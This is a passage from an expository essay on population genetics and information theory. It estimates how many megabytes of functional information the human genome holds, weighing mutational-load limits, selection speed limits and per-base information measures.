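(1 − 2μ)ⁿ ≈ e^(−2nμ) = e^(−U)

where U is the number of new harmful mutations per child. The shortfall, 1 − e^(−U), is the mutational load. To keep the population constant, couples would need an average of 2 × e^U children, of whom two survive and reproduce.

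The next table assumes that 40 percent of mutations in functional DNA are harmful. This figure comes from protein-coding sequence, where about 24 percent of mutations leave the protein unchanged, 4 percent cut it short, and roughly half of the rest are harmful.

| Functional share | Harmful mutations per child (U) | Mean fitness | Children needed per couple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 23.8 | 5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 43 billion |
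| 25% | 7.4 | 0.0006 | 3,400 |
| 10% | 3.0 | 0.05 | 39 |

The first and last rows are both impossible, yet the last row's 10 percent is close to what comparisons between species suggest. The first row is therefore not decisive evidence against ENCODE's 80 percent. *Mutation load under additive fitness effects* reports the same problem with a published estimate of 2.2 harmful mutations per child, which would require about 18 children per woman. Either far fewer mutations are harmful or the model is wrong about how many children selection requires.

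### Graur's limit

Graur (2017), in *An Upper Limit on the Functional Fraction of the Human Genome*, kept the classic model and calculated the largest share of the genome that could be functional under it. He used mutation rates from 1.0 to 2.5 in 100 million. For the share of mutations that are harmful, he used 4 percent (counting only those that cut a protein short), 40 percent (an intermediate estimate) and 76 percent (counting every change to a protein). Through most of human history, couples needed between 2.1 and 3.5 children to keep the population constant, so he set the tolerable maximum at 4 children per couple.

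Assuming the lowest mutation rate and the lowest share of harmful mutations, each couple would need to have 102 children if 80 percent of the genome were functional. If 15 percent were functional, they would need about 4, and the journal article gives 15 percent as the upper limit. The University of Houston's announcement, Kever's *New Limits to Functional Portion of Human Genome Reported*, gives an upper limit of 25 percent and a likely range of 10 to 15 percent.

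A counting error may explain the difference. *Mutational Load and the Functional Fraction of the Human Genome* (Galeota-Sprung, Sniegowski and Ewens, 2020) points out that the article counts the sites in both copies of the genome, although the formula already allows for two copies. With half as many sites, a genome that is 25 percent functional requires 3.7 children per couple, just under Graur's maximum.

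Both limits assume that only 4 percent of mutations in functional DNA are harmful. If 40 percent were harmful, then with the corrected number of sites, even a genome that is 5 percent functional would require about 7 children per couple. Graur wrote that if more than 20 percent of mutations in functional DNA were harmful, the functional share of the genome would have to be below 2 percent, which he called "clearly false". He concluded that the harmful share must be very small, but one could equally conclude that the model is wrong.

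A harmful share of 4 percent is less surprising given that Graur counts a stretch of DNA as functional if at least one possible mutation in it does harm. The model limits the product of the functional share and the harmful share. At 3.5 children per couple, U can be at most ln(1.75) = 0.56, or 0.75 percent of the 74 new mutations. This allows about 23 million bases at which every change is harmful, or 6 MB. The Zoonomia project individually identified 101 million constrained bases, so the classic limit is too low unless most changes at those bases are harmless.

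Some selection against harmful mutations may happen before birth. Van Oosterhout, Marcu and Immler (2022), in *Accounting for the genetic load in assisted reproductive technology*, write that it might contribute to the death of up to nearly 90 percent of fertilised eggs. If it caused all of those deaths, there would be ten conceptions for every birth, which would raise the limit on U by ln(10) = 2.3 and the ceiling to about 119 million bases, or 30 MB. But many embryos die because they have the wrong number of chromosomes, so the true allowance is smaller.

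Selection could also remove harmful mutations with fewer deaths or failures to reproduce if the mutations did more damage together than separately, an effect called synergistic epistasis. People with unusually many mutations would then die or fail to reproduce more often, so the number of mutations per person would vary less than chance predicts. Graur discusses a data set in which the variance was 0.93 times the expected value for mutations that disable genes, but 2.08 times for the much more numerous mutations that change a protein, which he took as evidence against synergy.

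### Fitness relative to competitors

The classic calculation compares the average person with someone who has no harmful mutations. Galeota-Sprung and colleagues object that no such person will ever live. If 5 percent of the genome is functional and each harmful mutation reduces fitness by half a percent, people carry an average of 320 harmful mutations, and the chance of carrying none is e^(−320).

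The number varies between people with a standard deviation of √320, or about 18. In a population of a billion, the luckiest person is about five standard deviations below the average and still has about 231 harmful mutations. Having 89 fewer than average raises that person's fitness to 1.56 times the average, while the imaginary perfect person would have 4.95 times the average. In general, the fittest person likely to exist has a relative fitness of

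e^(5 × √(nus))

where n is the number of functional sites, u is the rate of harmful mutation per site (5 in a billion) and s is here the cost of having two copies of a mutation. The strength of selection no longer cancels out.

| Functional share | Perfect genome | Fittest of a billion, s = 1% | Fittest of a billion, s = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.95 | 1.56 | 1.15 |
| 10% | 24 | 1.88 | 1.22 |
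| 25% | 3,000 | 2.72 | 1.37 |
| 100% | 8 × 10¹³ | 7.39 | 1.88 |

In a population where couples average two surviving children, a person with 2.72 times the average fitness would have between five and six, as many people have had. The 7.39 in the bottom row corresponds to about 15 surviving children, which isn't absurd for one person in a billion.

The disagreement is about how harmful mutations affect survival. In the classic model, a harmful mutation kills a fixed share of its carriers, regardless of how fit everyone else is. But if a valley has food for a hundred people, about a hundred will survive whatever the average newcomer's condition, and mutations only influence which hundred. *The disparity mutagenesis model predicts rescue of living things from catastrophic errors* describes simulations by Lesecque and colleagues in which selection worked this way, and human populations survived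 10 to 100 new harmful mutations per child. The 24 per child implied by an 80 percent functional genome is well within that range.

Galeota-Sprung and colleagues argue only that mutational load is poor evidence for a low functional share. They take no position on the actual share, and they think many of the criticisms of ENCODE's 80 percent figure are sound. According to a forum post, *Limits on functional fraction of human genome?*, Graur said he was one of the two reviewers of their paper and approved it without revision.

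### How many bits selection can supply

Other researchers have measured the effect of selection in bits. If selection spreads a variant from a frequency of 1 in 16 to the whole population, it has picked one possibility out of 16, which is 4 bits. In 1961 the geneticist Motoo Kimura estimated the maximum rate at about 1 bit per generation for a population that doubles by reproduction and then shrinks back to its original size.

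Robert Worden derived a similar speed limit in 1995, and restated it in a postscript, Worden (2022), *A Speed Limit for Evolution*. If a mating pair has an average of N offspring, the species can gain at most about

log₂(N ÷ 2)

bits per generation in the long run. Four offspring allow 1 bit and 16 allow 3. Worden counts information in traits, not in DNA. A species in which half the individuals have blue eyes and half have brown gains 1 bit if it ends up with blue eyes only.

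This limit would mean that brains have a simple design. Worden estimates that animals have gone through 100 million generations since brains appeared, each adding at most about 1 bit of information. If a tenth of that information went into the brain, its design contains at most 10 million bits, or 1.25 MB. The tenth is only an illustration, though, and Worden sees no simple relationship between his measure and the information in the genome.

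The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky turned the speed limit into a limit on how much DNA selection can maintain. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, reasoned roughly as follows:

1. Mammals can afford about 1 bit of selection per generation, which means that about half of the offspring die or fail to reproduce.
2. Each harmful mutation eventually costs one death, whether it is severe or mild. This is the classic load result in another form.
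3. Copying introduces about one error per 100 million bases per generation.
4. Selection can therefore maintain about 100 million meaningful bases, which at 2 bits each is 25 MB.

The limit of 100 million bases, or 25 MB, would be 3.2 percent of the genome. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed out in the comments that the argument implies a testable prediction, that no organism has more than 25 MB of functional DNA. The constraint estimates of 253 and 332 million bases are both well over the limit.

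### Why one death can remove many mutations

Yudkowsky wrote a simulation to confirm the bound, in which each pair of parents had four children and the fitter half of all the children survived to reproduce. With a mutation probability of 0.1 per position, the population maintained about 20 bits instead of the 10 he expected. Wei Dai, another commenter, rewrote the program and reported that the maintainable information grew as the inverse square of the mutation rate. Halving the mutation rate would then quadruple the amount, whereas Yudkowsky's argument implies that it would only double.

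According to a summary on LessWrong, the mistake is in the step from mutations to deaths. Even if every mutation causes a death, one death can remove many mutations, because the individuals who die tend to carry more of them.

Suppose each child has 24 new harmful mutations, as in the 80 percent case, and people carry an average of about 924, including the new ones. If parents mate at random and their genes mix freely, the standard deviation is √924, or about 30. In a bell curve, the lower half averages 0.8 standard deviations below the mean, so the half of the children with fewer mutations have about 900 each. If only they reproduce, the next generation starts again at 900, before new mutations are added. Selection has then removed 24 mutations per child, as many as arose, by preventing half the children from reproducing, which is the same 1 bit that Yudkowsky allowed.

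The number of functional positions that selection can maintain is proportional to the inverse square of the mutation rate. If a genome has G functional positions, each with a mutation rate of u, and a fixed fraction of them carry harmful mutations, then new mutations arrive in proportion to Gu and selection removes them in proportion to √G. The two balance when √G is proportional to 1 ÷ u, so G is proportional to 1 ÷ u². At a mutation rate of 10⁻⁸, G is on the order of 10¹⁶, far more positions than the human genome has.

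Natural selection doesn't rank children perfectly, and chance strongly influences who reproduces. But selection can also remove mutations as fast as they arise without a sharp cut-off, if people carry more of them. If each of the 24 new mutations reduces fitness by half a percent, the number per person settles at about 4,800. Imprecise selection therefore leaves the population further from perfect, but this matters little if everyone competes with others who carry a similar number of mutations.

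This result depends on sex because recombination, the mixing of the two parents' DNA, keeps producing children with unusually many or few mutations. In an asexual species, a child inherits all of its parent's harmful mutations and gains new ones. Yudkowsky's bound is about right for such a species if selection has to keep every position unchanged.

Yudkowsky added a concession to the post, writing that only the mathematics he had tried to work out himself should count as having failed. He suggested that readers cite the biologist George Williams's arguments and the low number of human genes instead of his calculation. He still found it hard to see why a fully meaningful genome would contain fewer than 25,000 genes. That doubt is reasonable, but it rests on evidence about genes and doesn't support the 25 MB figure.

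### The dispute over sex and the speed limit

The physicist David MacKay had already analysed the effect of recombination in a 1999 paper and in a chapter of his information theory textbook, *Why have sex? Information acquisition and evolution* (MacKay 2002, chapter 20 of the draft). In his model, a genome has G positions, each either good or bad, and fitness is the number of good positions. The population doubles each generation, and the fitter half survives.

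A random genome with G positions has G ÷ 2 good ones on average, with a standard deviation of √G ÷ 2. Keeping the better half of the population raises the average by 0.8 standard deviations, or 0.4 × √G. Recombination restores most of the variation, so the next generation can gain a similar amount. With 100 million positions, the gain is about 4,000 good positions per generation. Without recombination, the whole population gains about 1 bit per generation.

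Worden rejects this model in his postscript. He objects that MacKay never defined genetic information properly, and that fitness isn't a sum of independent contributions. How well a protein folds isn't proportional to the number of correct letters in its gene, and a chain of chemical reactions fails if one enzyme is missing. He also works through an example of a trait that needs 40 bits and raises fitness by 20 percent. If it evolves in ten steps of 4 bits, each step takes about 130 generations to spread, which averages 0.03 bits per generation.

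The objection about definitions is fair, because a random genome in MacKay's model starts with half its positions good even though nothing has put information into it. The 40-bit example is weaker because it follows a single trait, while the speed in MacKay's model comes from recombination letting thousands of positions improve at the same time. It also matters little that fitness is closer to a product than a sum. A product of many factors, each close to 1, behaves like a sum after taking logarithms, and Galeota-Sprung and colleagues assumed multiplication throughout. Worden's argument is stronger for complex organs whose parts are useless separately. MacKay's rate is therefore a poor guide to how fast an eye can evolve, but a fair one for traits such as height, which depend on thousands of variants with small effects.

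### Breeding as a communication channel

The computer scientist Chris Watkins uses a thought experiment to define information more cleanly in *Selective Breeding analysed as a Communication Channel* (2008). A geneticist named Alice is in prison and can send messages only by breeding fruit flies. She chooses which flies reproduce, and after many generations she releases them. Her colleague Bob catches one fly, sequences its genome and decodes the message. The longest message she can reliably send measures how much information selection can put into a genome.

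If Alice keeps every letter of a short genome exactly as she wants it, she can maintain only about ln(2) ÷ u positions, where u is the mutation rate. At 10⁻⁸ this is 69 million, close to Yudkowsky's 100 million. With a much longer genome she can settle for making each position slightly more likely than chance to have the letter she wants. One position then carries almost nothing, but the total approaches

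0.11 ÷ u²

bits, provided that the flies reproduce sexually and number more than about 1 ÷ 4u. For an asexual species the total is only about log(population size) ÷ u. Watkins simulated populations of 500 with genomes of up to a million positions, and the advantage of sex was large at low mutation rates.

Watkins compares these diffuse messages to error-correcting codes, which spread information over many symbols so that a few errors do little damage. He suggests that junk DNA has the capacity for such messages, and that evolution is likely to use capacity where it exists. The second suggestion doesn't follow from the mathematics. Alice can choose a code that suits her channel, but an embryo needs a mechanism to add up millions of faint biases, and Watkins leaves open whether such codes evolve.

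### Information maintained at a given cost

The most general treatment is by Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*. They define genetic information as the difference between the genomes that evolution produces with selection and those it would produce without. If a letter x would have the probability φ(x) without selection and has the probability ψ(x) with it, the information at that position is the sum over the letters of

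ψ(x) × log₂(ψ(x) ÷ φ(x))

Without selection, each of the four letters might have a probability of 25 percent at a position in the genome. If selection makes one letter certain, the position holds 2 bits. If selection only raises that letter to 40 percent and leaves the others at 20 percent each, the position holds 0.078 bits.

They also measure the cost of selection in bits, based on how much fitness varies within the population. If half the population has no offspring and the other half has twice the average number, the cost is 1 bit. The amount of information that selection can maintain per unit of cost then depends on its strength at each position:

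- Under strong selection, it is about ln(2) ÷ μ.
- Under weak selection, it is about N ÷ (μ × (1 + 4Nμ)), where N is the population size.

With μ at 1.2 in 100 million, strong selection maintains 58 million bits, or 7 MB, per unit of cost. The model has two possible letters per position. With four, a fully determined position holds twice as much information, so the total is 14 MB, not far from Yudkowsky's result. With N at 10,000, the value Hledík and colleagues use for humans, the weak-selection formula gives over 800 billion bits, or more than 100 GB, which is far more than the genome can hold.

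Weak selection maintains information at a lower cost of selection because it uses variation that the population has anyway. Strong selection removes each mutation as soon as it appears, and every removal adds to the cost. To test the formula, Hledík and colleagues simulated a population of 40 with 1,000 positions that recombined freely. Selection maintained 88 bits in total, or 0.088 per position, at a cost of 0.0012 bits per generation. That is 71,000 bits per unit of cost, compared with a theoretical limit of 74,000. When they made selection much stronger or removed recombination, positions interfered with one another and the population maintained less information for the same cost.

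The same approach explains the older limits on how fast selection can accumulate information. Hledík and colleagues prove that a population can accumulate up to roughly N times as much information per unit of selection cost as Kimura and Worden thought, but only when selection on each position is weak. In principle, a population could accumulate 600 million bits, or 75 MB, in a million generations at a modest cost. They doubt this happened, because some selection was surely strong and some reversed earlier gains.

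Their result also applies to DNA that looks neutral in comparisons between species. Selection might slightly favor one letter at such a base even if it's too weak to keep that letter there, and these small biases could add up. If each of the 2.8 billion bases outside the constrained tenth of the genome held 0.088 bits, as in the simulation, the total would be 31 MB. Under weak selection the information falls with the square of the selection strength, so selection a quarter as strong would leave only 2 MB. Nobody has shown that most of these bases have any bias, but the calculation gives a rough estimate of how much information measurements of constraint could miss.

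Hledík and colleagues didn't find a general upper bound on how much information selection can maintain, and they caution that their formulas don't yet give the information content of any real genome. *Genetic information and biological optimization*, a thesis from the same institute, again identifies population size and variation in fitness as the most important quantities.

### Which ceilings bind

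The classic result still holds for mutations that kill or sterilise their carriers regardless of competition, such as one that leaves an embryo unable to build ribosomes. At 3.5 children per couple, the calculation above allows about 23 million bases at which every change has such an effect. Dukler and colleagues estimated that 11 to 21 million bases are under very strong selection, which implies an average of 0.25 to 0.5 new, strongly harmful mutations per child. If all of these mutations caused death after birth, couples would need 2.6 to 3.3 children to make up for the losses. Humans could have sustained that, but not several times as many such bases, unless most of the deaths came early in pregnancy.

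Even relative selection can't maintain every possible genome. If 80 percent of the genome were functional and two copies of a typical harmful mutation reduced fitness by 10 percent, the formula of Galeota-Sprung and colleagues would give the fittest person in a billion almost 300 times the average number of children. If the reduction were 1 percent, that person would have 6 times the average. Load therefore rules out a genome in which 80 percent of the bases matter a great deal, but not one in which most of them matter very little.

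None of these upper limits applies to DNA that is useful only for its bulk, because changing its letters does no harm. Graur (2016), in *The evolution of imperfection and imperfection of evolution*, calls it "indifferent" DNA.

The ceilings don't show whether the functional share is nearer 5 or 15 percent. If selection is relative and two copies of a harmful mutation reduce fitness by 1 percent, the fittest person in a billion needs 1.6 times the average number of children if the functional share is 5 percent and 2.2 times if it is 15 percent, both easily achievable. In the classic model, if 40 percent of mutations in functional DNA are harmful, couples need 9 children at a 5 percent functional share and 174 at 15 percent, which would rule out both. If only 4 percent are harmful, they need 2.3 and 3.1, which would allow both. To accept a functional share of 5 percent and reject 15, we would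 have to know that selection works as the classic model assumes and that about 5 to 15 percent of mutations in functional DNA are harmful. Graur took his values for the harmful fraction from protein-coding sequence because there was no comparable figure for regulatory DNA, which makes up most of the functional genome.

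## Converting functional bases into bits

The number of bytes in a set of functional bases depends on how many bits each base holds. A base holds the full 2 bits only if selection eliminates all three alternatives, and many functional bases tolerate some of them. For the number of bases counted, the megabyte figures given so far for constrained DNA are therefore upper limits, and the true totals may be half as large.

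### What one base is worth

Imagine the same position in a large number of genomes that all work equally well, and let p be the share of them that have a given letter there. The information at that position is

2 − H

bits, where H is the entropy, the sum of p × log₂(1/p) over the four letters. The entropy measures how unsure we would be about the letter in the next genome. For a letter drawn at random it is 2 bits, so the formula gives the amount of uncertainty that selection has removed.

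If every genome has an A at the position, H is 0 and the base holds 2 bits. If half the genomes have a C and half have a T, H is 1 and the base holds 1 bit. If all four letters are equally common, H is 2 and the base holds 0 bits.

The amount of information in the third letter of a coding triplet depends on the amino acid. GGA, GGC, GGG and GGT all code for glycine, so the third letter holds 0 bits. Cysteine has two triplets, TGC and TGT, so the third letter holds 1 bit. Isoleucine allows three third letters, so the letter holds 2 − log₂3 = 0.42 bits. Methionine has only ATG, so the G holds the full 2 bits. The average over the 61 triplets that code for amino acids is 0.48 bits, if all are equally common.

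The same reasoning works for whole triplets. There are 64 of them, so an amino acid with k triplets takes 6 − log₂k bits to specify. That is 6 bits for tryptophan, which has one triplet, and 3.4 bits for leucine, which has six. The average is 4.2 bits per triplet, or 1.4 per base. If every amino acid in every human protein had to be exactly the one it is, the genome's about 31 million coding bases would hold 5.4 MB, compared with 7.75 MB at 2 bits per base. The figure is lowered by the many substitutions that proteins tolerate and raised a little by third letters that matter for reasons unrelated to the protein.

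Most constrained bases fall between these cases, because selection favours one letter but doesn't always keep it. A standard model of selection and chance can estimate how much information they hold, assuming that one letter is better than the other three and all mutations are equally likely. In this model, a base that changes at half the neutral rate has the favoured letter about 80 percent of the time and holds about 0.95 bits. A base that changes at a fifth of the neutral rate has it about 94 percent of the time and holds about 1.6 bits.

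### Measuring a binding site

Outside coding sequence, the best-understood constrained sequences are the sites where transcription factors bind. *Information Content of Binding Sites on Nucleotide Sequences* (Schneider, Stormo and colleagues, 1986) introduced the usual way to measure their information content. Researchers align a protein's known binding sites in a genome, count the bases at each position, and calculate 2 − H, where H is the entropy of the base frequencies in bits. They then add up the results across positions.

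The bacterial enzyme HincII, for example, cuts DNA at the sequence GT, then C or T, then A or G, then AC. Four of the six positions are fixed and two allow either of two letters, so the site holds 4 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 10 bits.

Transcription factors accept more variation in their binding sites. One of them, LexA, controls a set of genes that the bacterium *E. coli* uses when its DNA is damaged. Schneider and colleagues had seven LexA binding sites. Because LexA binds symmetrically, they could read each site on both strands, which gave them 14 sequences. If 12 of the 14 had a T at some position and the other two had an A, H would be 0.59 and the position would hold 1.41 bits. They also corrected for the small sample, since a few random sequences will partly agree by chance. With six sequences, random DNA appears to hold 0.44 bits per base.

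The LexA site came to 21.1 bits over 20 positions, or just over 1 bit per base. Its two most conserved stretches are each three bases long and can supply at most 12 bits between them. At least 9 bits must therefore come from weaker preferences at the other 14 positions, which a record of only the fixed bases would leave out.

### Why the number of sites matters

A pattern worth R bits matches random DNA at about one position in 2^R. If a protein could bind at any of G positions in a genome but should bind at only n of them, its pattern needs about

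log₂(G ÷ n)

bits. With fewer bits, the protein would also bind to accidental matches. Extra bits would serve no purpose, so selection would not protect them from mutation.

Schneider and colleagues took the *E. coli* genome to be 3.9 million bases long. LexA can bind in either direction, which doubles both the possible positions, to 7.8 million, and the known sites, from at least 11 to 22. Locating the sites therefore takes log₂(7.8 million ÷ 22) = 18.4 bits, fairly close to the 21.1 that they measured. Ribosomes have far more binding sites, an estimated 2,574 in 3.9 million positions of RNA, so they need only 10.6 bits per site, and the measured value was 11.0. Across six such systems, the surpluses and shortfalls almost cancelled, leaving the measured and predicted totals 0.7 bits apart out of more than 100.

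The exception was the virus T7, whose polymerase (the enzyme that copies its genes into RNA) needs about 16.5 bits to find its starting points, but those sites hold 35.4 bits. Schneider and colleagues suggested that a second protein also binds there, because the sites contain a symmetrical pattern that alone holds 16.4 bits.

Oddly, the formula implies that junk DNA can increase the amount of functional information a genome needs. If the genome doubles in length and the number of sites stays the same, each site needs 1 more bit to be distinguished from the rest of the genome.

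The match between the two quantities may not be a general law. *A reexamination of information theory-based methods for DNA-binding site identification* points out that the theory treats a protein as either binding to a sequence or not. A simulation that Schneider published in 2000, in which the information in binding sites evolved from nearly zero to the predicted amount, used the same simplification. Real transcription factors bind different sequences with a range of strengths. The criticism applies to the predicted number of bits, not to the measurement of a site's letter preferences.

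### Human binding sites

The prediction fails badly for humans. In *Different gene regulation strategies revealed by analysis of binding motifs*, Wunderlich and Mirny (2009) analysed the DNA patterns recognised by 969 transcription factors from bacteria, yeast and multicellular organisms. The average bacterial pattern held about 23 bits, slightly more than the 22 needed to find a single place in the *E. coli* genome. The average pattern in multicellular organisms held only 12.1 bits, but finding a single place in the human genome takes 31. A 12.1-bit pattern occurs by chance about once every 4,000 bases, or some 700,000 times in the human genome.

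Wunderlich and Mirny concluded that a human regulatory region is recognized by its cluster of binding sites. They calculated that a 12.1-bit site contributes only 2.9 bits to the cluster if it can lie anywhere in a region of 600 bases, because having 600 possible positions makes a chance match much more likely and subtracts log₂600 = 9.2 bits. Twelve such sites supply about 35 bits, just above the 31 needed to specify a unique location in the genome.

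If a typical site is 10 bases long, it holds 1.2 bits per base when its position is fixed. But if the enhancer would work just as well with the site somewhere else, the organism needs only 0.29 bits per base. Measurements of constraint are closer to the first case, because a mutation that breaks an existing site does harm even if a replacement could eventually evolve nearby. The turnover of binding sites between species suggests that such replacements are common.

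### From percentages to megabytes

The calculation itself is short. At 8.2 percent, the estimate from insertions and deletions, the functional part of the genome has

0.082 × 3.1 billion = 254 million bases

and at 2 bits each these hold 508 million bits, or 64 MB. At 1 bit each they hold 32 MB.

| Constrained share of the genome | Bases | At most (2 bits per base) | At 1 bit per base |
|---|---|---|---|
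| 3.5% | 109 million | 27 MB | 14 MB |
| 8.2% | 254 million | 64 MB | 32 MB |
| 10.7% | 332 million | 83 MB | 41 MB |

The top row is slightly too high for Zoonomia's 101 million individually identified bases, which hold at most 25 MB. The disputed limit from mutation and selection is also 25 MB, but this is a coincidence.

One bit per base is a round number rather than a measurement, but it is close to several rough estimates: at most 1.4 bits for coding sequence, 1.1 for LexA binding sites, 1.2 for a typical human binding site, and 0.95 for a base that changes at half the neutral rate. If much of the constrained sequence consists of spacers whose length matters more than their exact bases, the average could be well below 1.

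The density should also differ between rows. Most of the bases that passed Zoonomia's individual test must be close to fixed, while selection on the rest of the 10.7 percent is probably weaker. Suppose the 101 million bases that passed change at a fifth of the neutral rate and the other 231 million at half of it. The first group then holds 1.6 bits per base and the second 0.95, for a total of about 48 MB, or an average of 1.15 bits per base. Allowing for the strength of selection brings the larger Zoonomia estimate down by almost half.

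### When bases depend on each other

Adding up the bits at each base assumes that the letters selection tolerates at one position don't depend on the letters elsewhere, which is often false. For ribosomal RNA to fold into shape, for example, many distant letters have to pair with each other. If only the standard pairs work, selection tolerates 4 of the 16 possible combinations at two paired positions, so together they hold log₂(16 ÷ 4) = 2 bits.

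Calculating the information in two paired letters one position at a time can give a total that is too low or too high. Over a long period of evolution, the two letters can change together until all four possible letters are equally common at each position. The formula 2 − H then gives 0 bits for each position and 0 for the pair. But if someone mutates one letter at a time in a living cell, every change breaks the pair, so they count 2 bits for each position and 4 in total. Overcounting is the greater concern for the megabyte table, because constraint over short periods resembles a test of single mutations.

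The biochemist Jack Szostak proposed a measure in 2003 that avoids both errors by considering whole sequences. He and Robert Hazen developed it with colleagues in *Functional Information and the Emergence of Biocomplexity* (2007). If M of the N possible sequences do a job at least as well as required, the functional information is

−log₂(M ÷ N)

The chapter's example is a ten-letter message to the fire brigade about a fire at the corner of Main and Maple Streets. FIREONMAIN and MAPLENMAIN would probably work, and so would some misspellings. If about 1,000 of the 26^10 possible messages work, the functional information is 37 bits (the chapter prints 36), compared with 47 bits if only one works.

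The number of bits, I, is roughly how much one person would have to send another to identify a working genome if both had the same long list of random genomes. If one genome in 2^I works, the first working one will usually be around number 2^I in the list, and writing down its position takes about I bits.

The number of bits depends on how well the sequence has to work. Carothers, Oestreich and colleagues (2004) compared 11 RNA molecules that bind GTP, a small molecule found in all cells. A structure that bound ten times more tightly took about 10 more bits to specify, equivalent to fixing five more bases. Similarly, a genome that produces a person of average health presumably takes more bits to specify than one that produces a slightly less healthy person, so the amount of functional information in the genome depends on the standard of health used.

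*On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems* suggests that functional information could play the same role in a law of evolving systems that mass or energy plays in other natural laws. Calculating it for a human genome would require counting the sequences that work, which nobody can do. A stretch of only 100 bases has 4^100 possible sequences, more than anyone could test, and the genome has 3.1 billion bases.

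### Adami's per-site information

*From Entropy to Information* (Adami and LaBar, 2015) shows how Szostak's measure relates to the per-site sum. It defines the information in a sequence as the entropy of all possible sequences minus the entropy of those that work in a given environment. If the working sequences are all equally likely, this gives Szostak's formula. The exact entropy of the working sequences is the sum of the entropies at each position, corrected for dependence between pairs of positions, then among triplets, and so on. The per-site sum leaves out these corrections, so whenever positions depend on each other it overestimates the entropy of the working sequences and underestimates the information.

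The idea can be tested in Avida, a computer world in which short programs copy themselves. Each program is a string of instructions drawn from a set of 26. Among a billion random programs of 15 instructions, 58 could copy themselves. Their functional information is log₂(1 billion ÷ 58) ≈ 24 bits, about a third of the 70.5 bits needed to write down 15 instructions.

Adding up information site by site ignores how the sites depend on each other. For example, a billion random programs of eight instructions included six replicators. With each instruction written as a letter, two of the six contain the string *xrchc* and the other four end in *gb*. These look like two separate solutions. A per-site sum would also count mixtures that start like one solution and end like the other, most of which probably don't replicate.

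Adami and LaBar took 8 percent of the human genome to be functional and concluded that it codes for about half a billion bits, or 62 MB. Their calculation is the same as the one in the table, at 2 bits per base. In a footnote, they called this an upper limit because protein-coding DNA is variable and redundant. They didn't expect the true value to be much lower, since coding DNA is only about 1 percent of the genome and they considered regulatory DNA much less redundant.

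The second half of that argument looks doubtful. Human transcription factors bind many variants of their sites, and the sites can often work at different positions within an enhancer. By the calculation for clustered sites, about one in 2^35 random sequences of 600 bases would contain all 12 sites. If each of the 926,535 elements in ENCODE's 2020 registry needed 35 bits, the total would be only 4 MB, but the constrained noncoding bases in the 8.2 percent estimate would take 28 MB even at 1 bit each.

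The 4 MB figure is a rough illustration and probably too low for functional elements. Thirty-five bits are enough to distinguish an enhancer from an accidental cluster, but controlling how strongly a gene is expressed, and in which cells, may require particular spacing or binding strengths. Still, the calculation suggests that regulatory DNA can vary more without losing its function than Adami and LaBar assumed, and that counting constrained bases may exaggerate how much information the organism needs.

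### Parkhomchuk's density

In *Information Theory of Genomes*, Parkhomchuk estimated the information in the human genome without deciding which bases are functional. Parkhomchuk first cut the genome into pieces of 5,000 bases and measured how evenly the 16 two-letter combinations occur in each piece. If all 16 are equally common, the entropy is 4 bits. Pieces with an entropy close to 4 bits had the most coding sequence and about half as many common variants among people as other DNA.

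Parkhomchuk then fitted a curve to the amount of coding sequence, assuming that noncoding information rises in proportion and that a piece with maximum entropy would hold 2 bits per base. On this curve, the most functional human regions hold about 1 bit per base. The average for the whole genome is 0.062 bits per base, or 160 megabits (20 MB) across the 2.6 billion bases analysed. If all this information were in the 254 million constrained bases, they would average 0.63 bits each.

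The figure of 1 bit per base is an average over large regions that include useless bases, so it doesn't directly support using 1 bit for each functional base. A deeper problem is that random DNA has an entropy of almost exactly 4 bits, so high entropy can't distinguish function from noise. The estimate assumes that noncoding information accompanies genes in a fixed proportion, and the analysis doesn't test how bases within a region depend on each other. Some results for other species are also surprising, such as the mosquito's 67 megabits, which is more than the pufferfish's 60. Parkhomchuk calls the mosquito's value the most suspicious and attributes it to the insect's complicated life in several habitats.

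### The 13 megabits of Gulko and Siepel

The 13 megabits that Gulko and Siepel reported in their preprint come to 1.6 MB, about the size of a digital photograph. The abstract in *Nature Genetics* repeats their estimate that 8 percent of bases are constrained but omits the 13 megabits.

The two figures are compatible because they measure different things. Gulko and Siepel measured the entropy of the genetic differences in their data set, and found that mutation and chance account for most of it. The 13 megabits are the part associated with natural selection. This is why dividing them among the 248 million bases in eight percent of the genome gives only 0.05 bits for each.

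That part must be small because humans and other primates still share most of their letters even where selection does nothing. Suppose a neutral base has a 1 percent chance of differing anywhere in the data set. Our uncertainty about whether it differs is then 0.08 bits, so selection that forbids any change at that base removes only 0.08 bits, although the organism needs that exact letter and specifying it fully takes 2 bits. Even perfect constraint at all 248 million bases would register as only 20 megabits.

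Adding more distant species would raise the 13-megabit (1.6 MB) figure, because neutral bases would have had more time to change and selection would have had to prevent more changes. But the information a human needs would stay the same. The figure therefore measures how much selection explains in one collection of genomes, and it is not a low estimate of the genome's functional information.

### The shortest genome for the same person

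Dynomight defines "phenotypic Kolmogorov complexity" as the length of the shortest compressed genome that would still produce the same person. This definition accounts for every dependence between bases, since the only test is whether the whole genome works. It also allows changes that may never have occurred in evolution, such as moving genes around or replacing a long regulatory region with a shorter one that does the same job.

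The shortest possible genome could therefore be much smaller than the constrained part of the real one. Using their own measure of information, Hledík and colleagues prove a related result, that selection can never put more information into an organism's traits than into its genome. The genome can hold more because several genomes may produce the same trait, and selection may favor one of them for another reason, such as being less easily damaged by mutations.

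Dynomight guesses that one could remove at least 75 percent of human DNA but no more than 98 percent, and calculates that the rest holds 60 to 750 MB. That range is twice as high as it should be, because the calculation starts from 12 billion bits, which is already 2 bits for each of the 6 billion bases in a body cell, and then multiplies by 2 bits per base again. Without the second multiplication, 2 to 25 percent of 12 billion bits is 240 million to 3 billion bits, or 30 to 375 MB.

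That range counts both copies of the genome. Halving it gives about 15 to 188 MB for one copy, which is the range to compare with the other estimates. This range still counts 2 bits for every base that couldn't be removed, because the calculation doesn't compress those bases.

Dynomight acknowledges that the 75 and 98 percent figures are guesses, and no experiment has come close to testing them. Dynomight also notes in a footnote that the definition doesn't specify how similar the person has to be. Removing a useless stretch of DNA makes every cell slightly lighter, so a strict enough standard would rule out removing anything. A looser standard might allow a genome that slightly raises the risk of disease at age 80, but nobody knows how many megabytes that would save.

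## Turning the bits into a parameter count: the genome anchor

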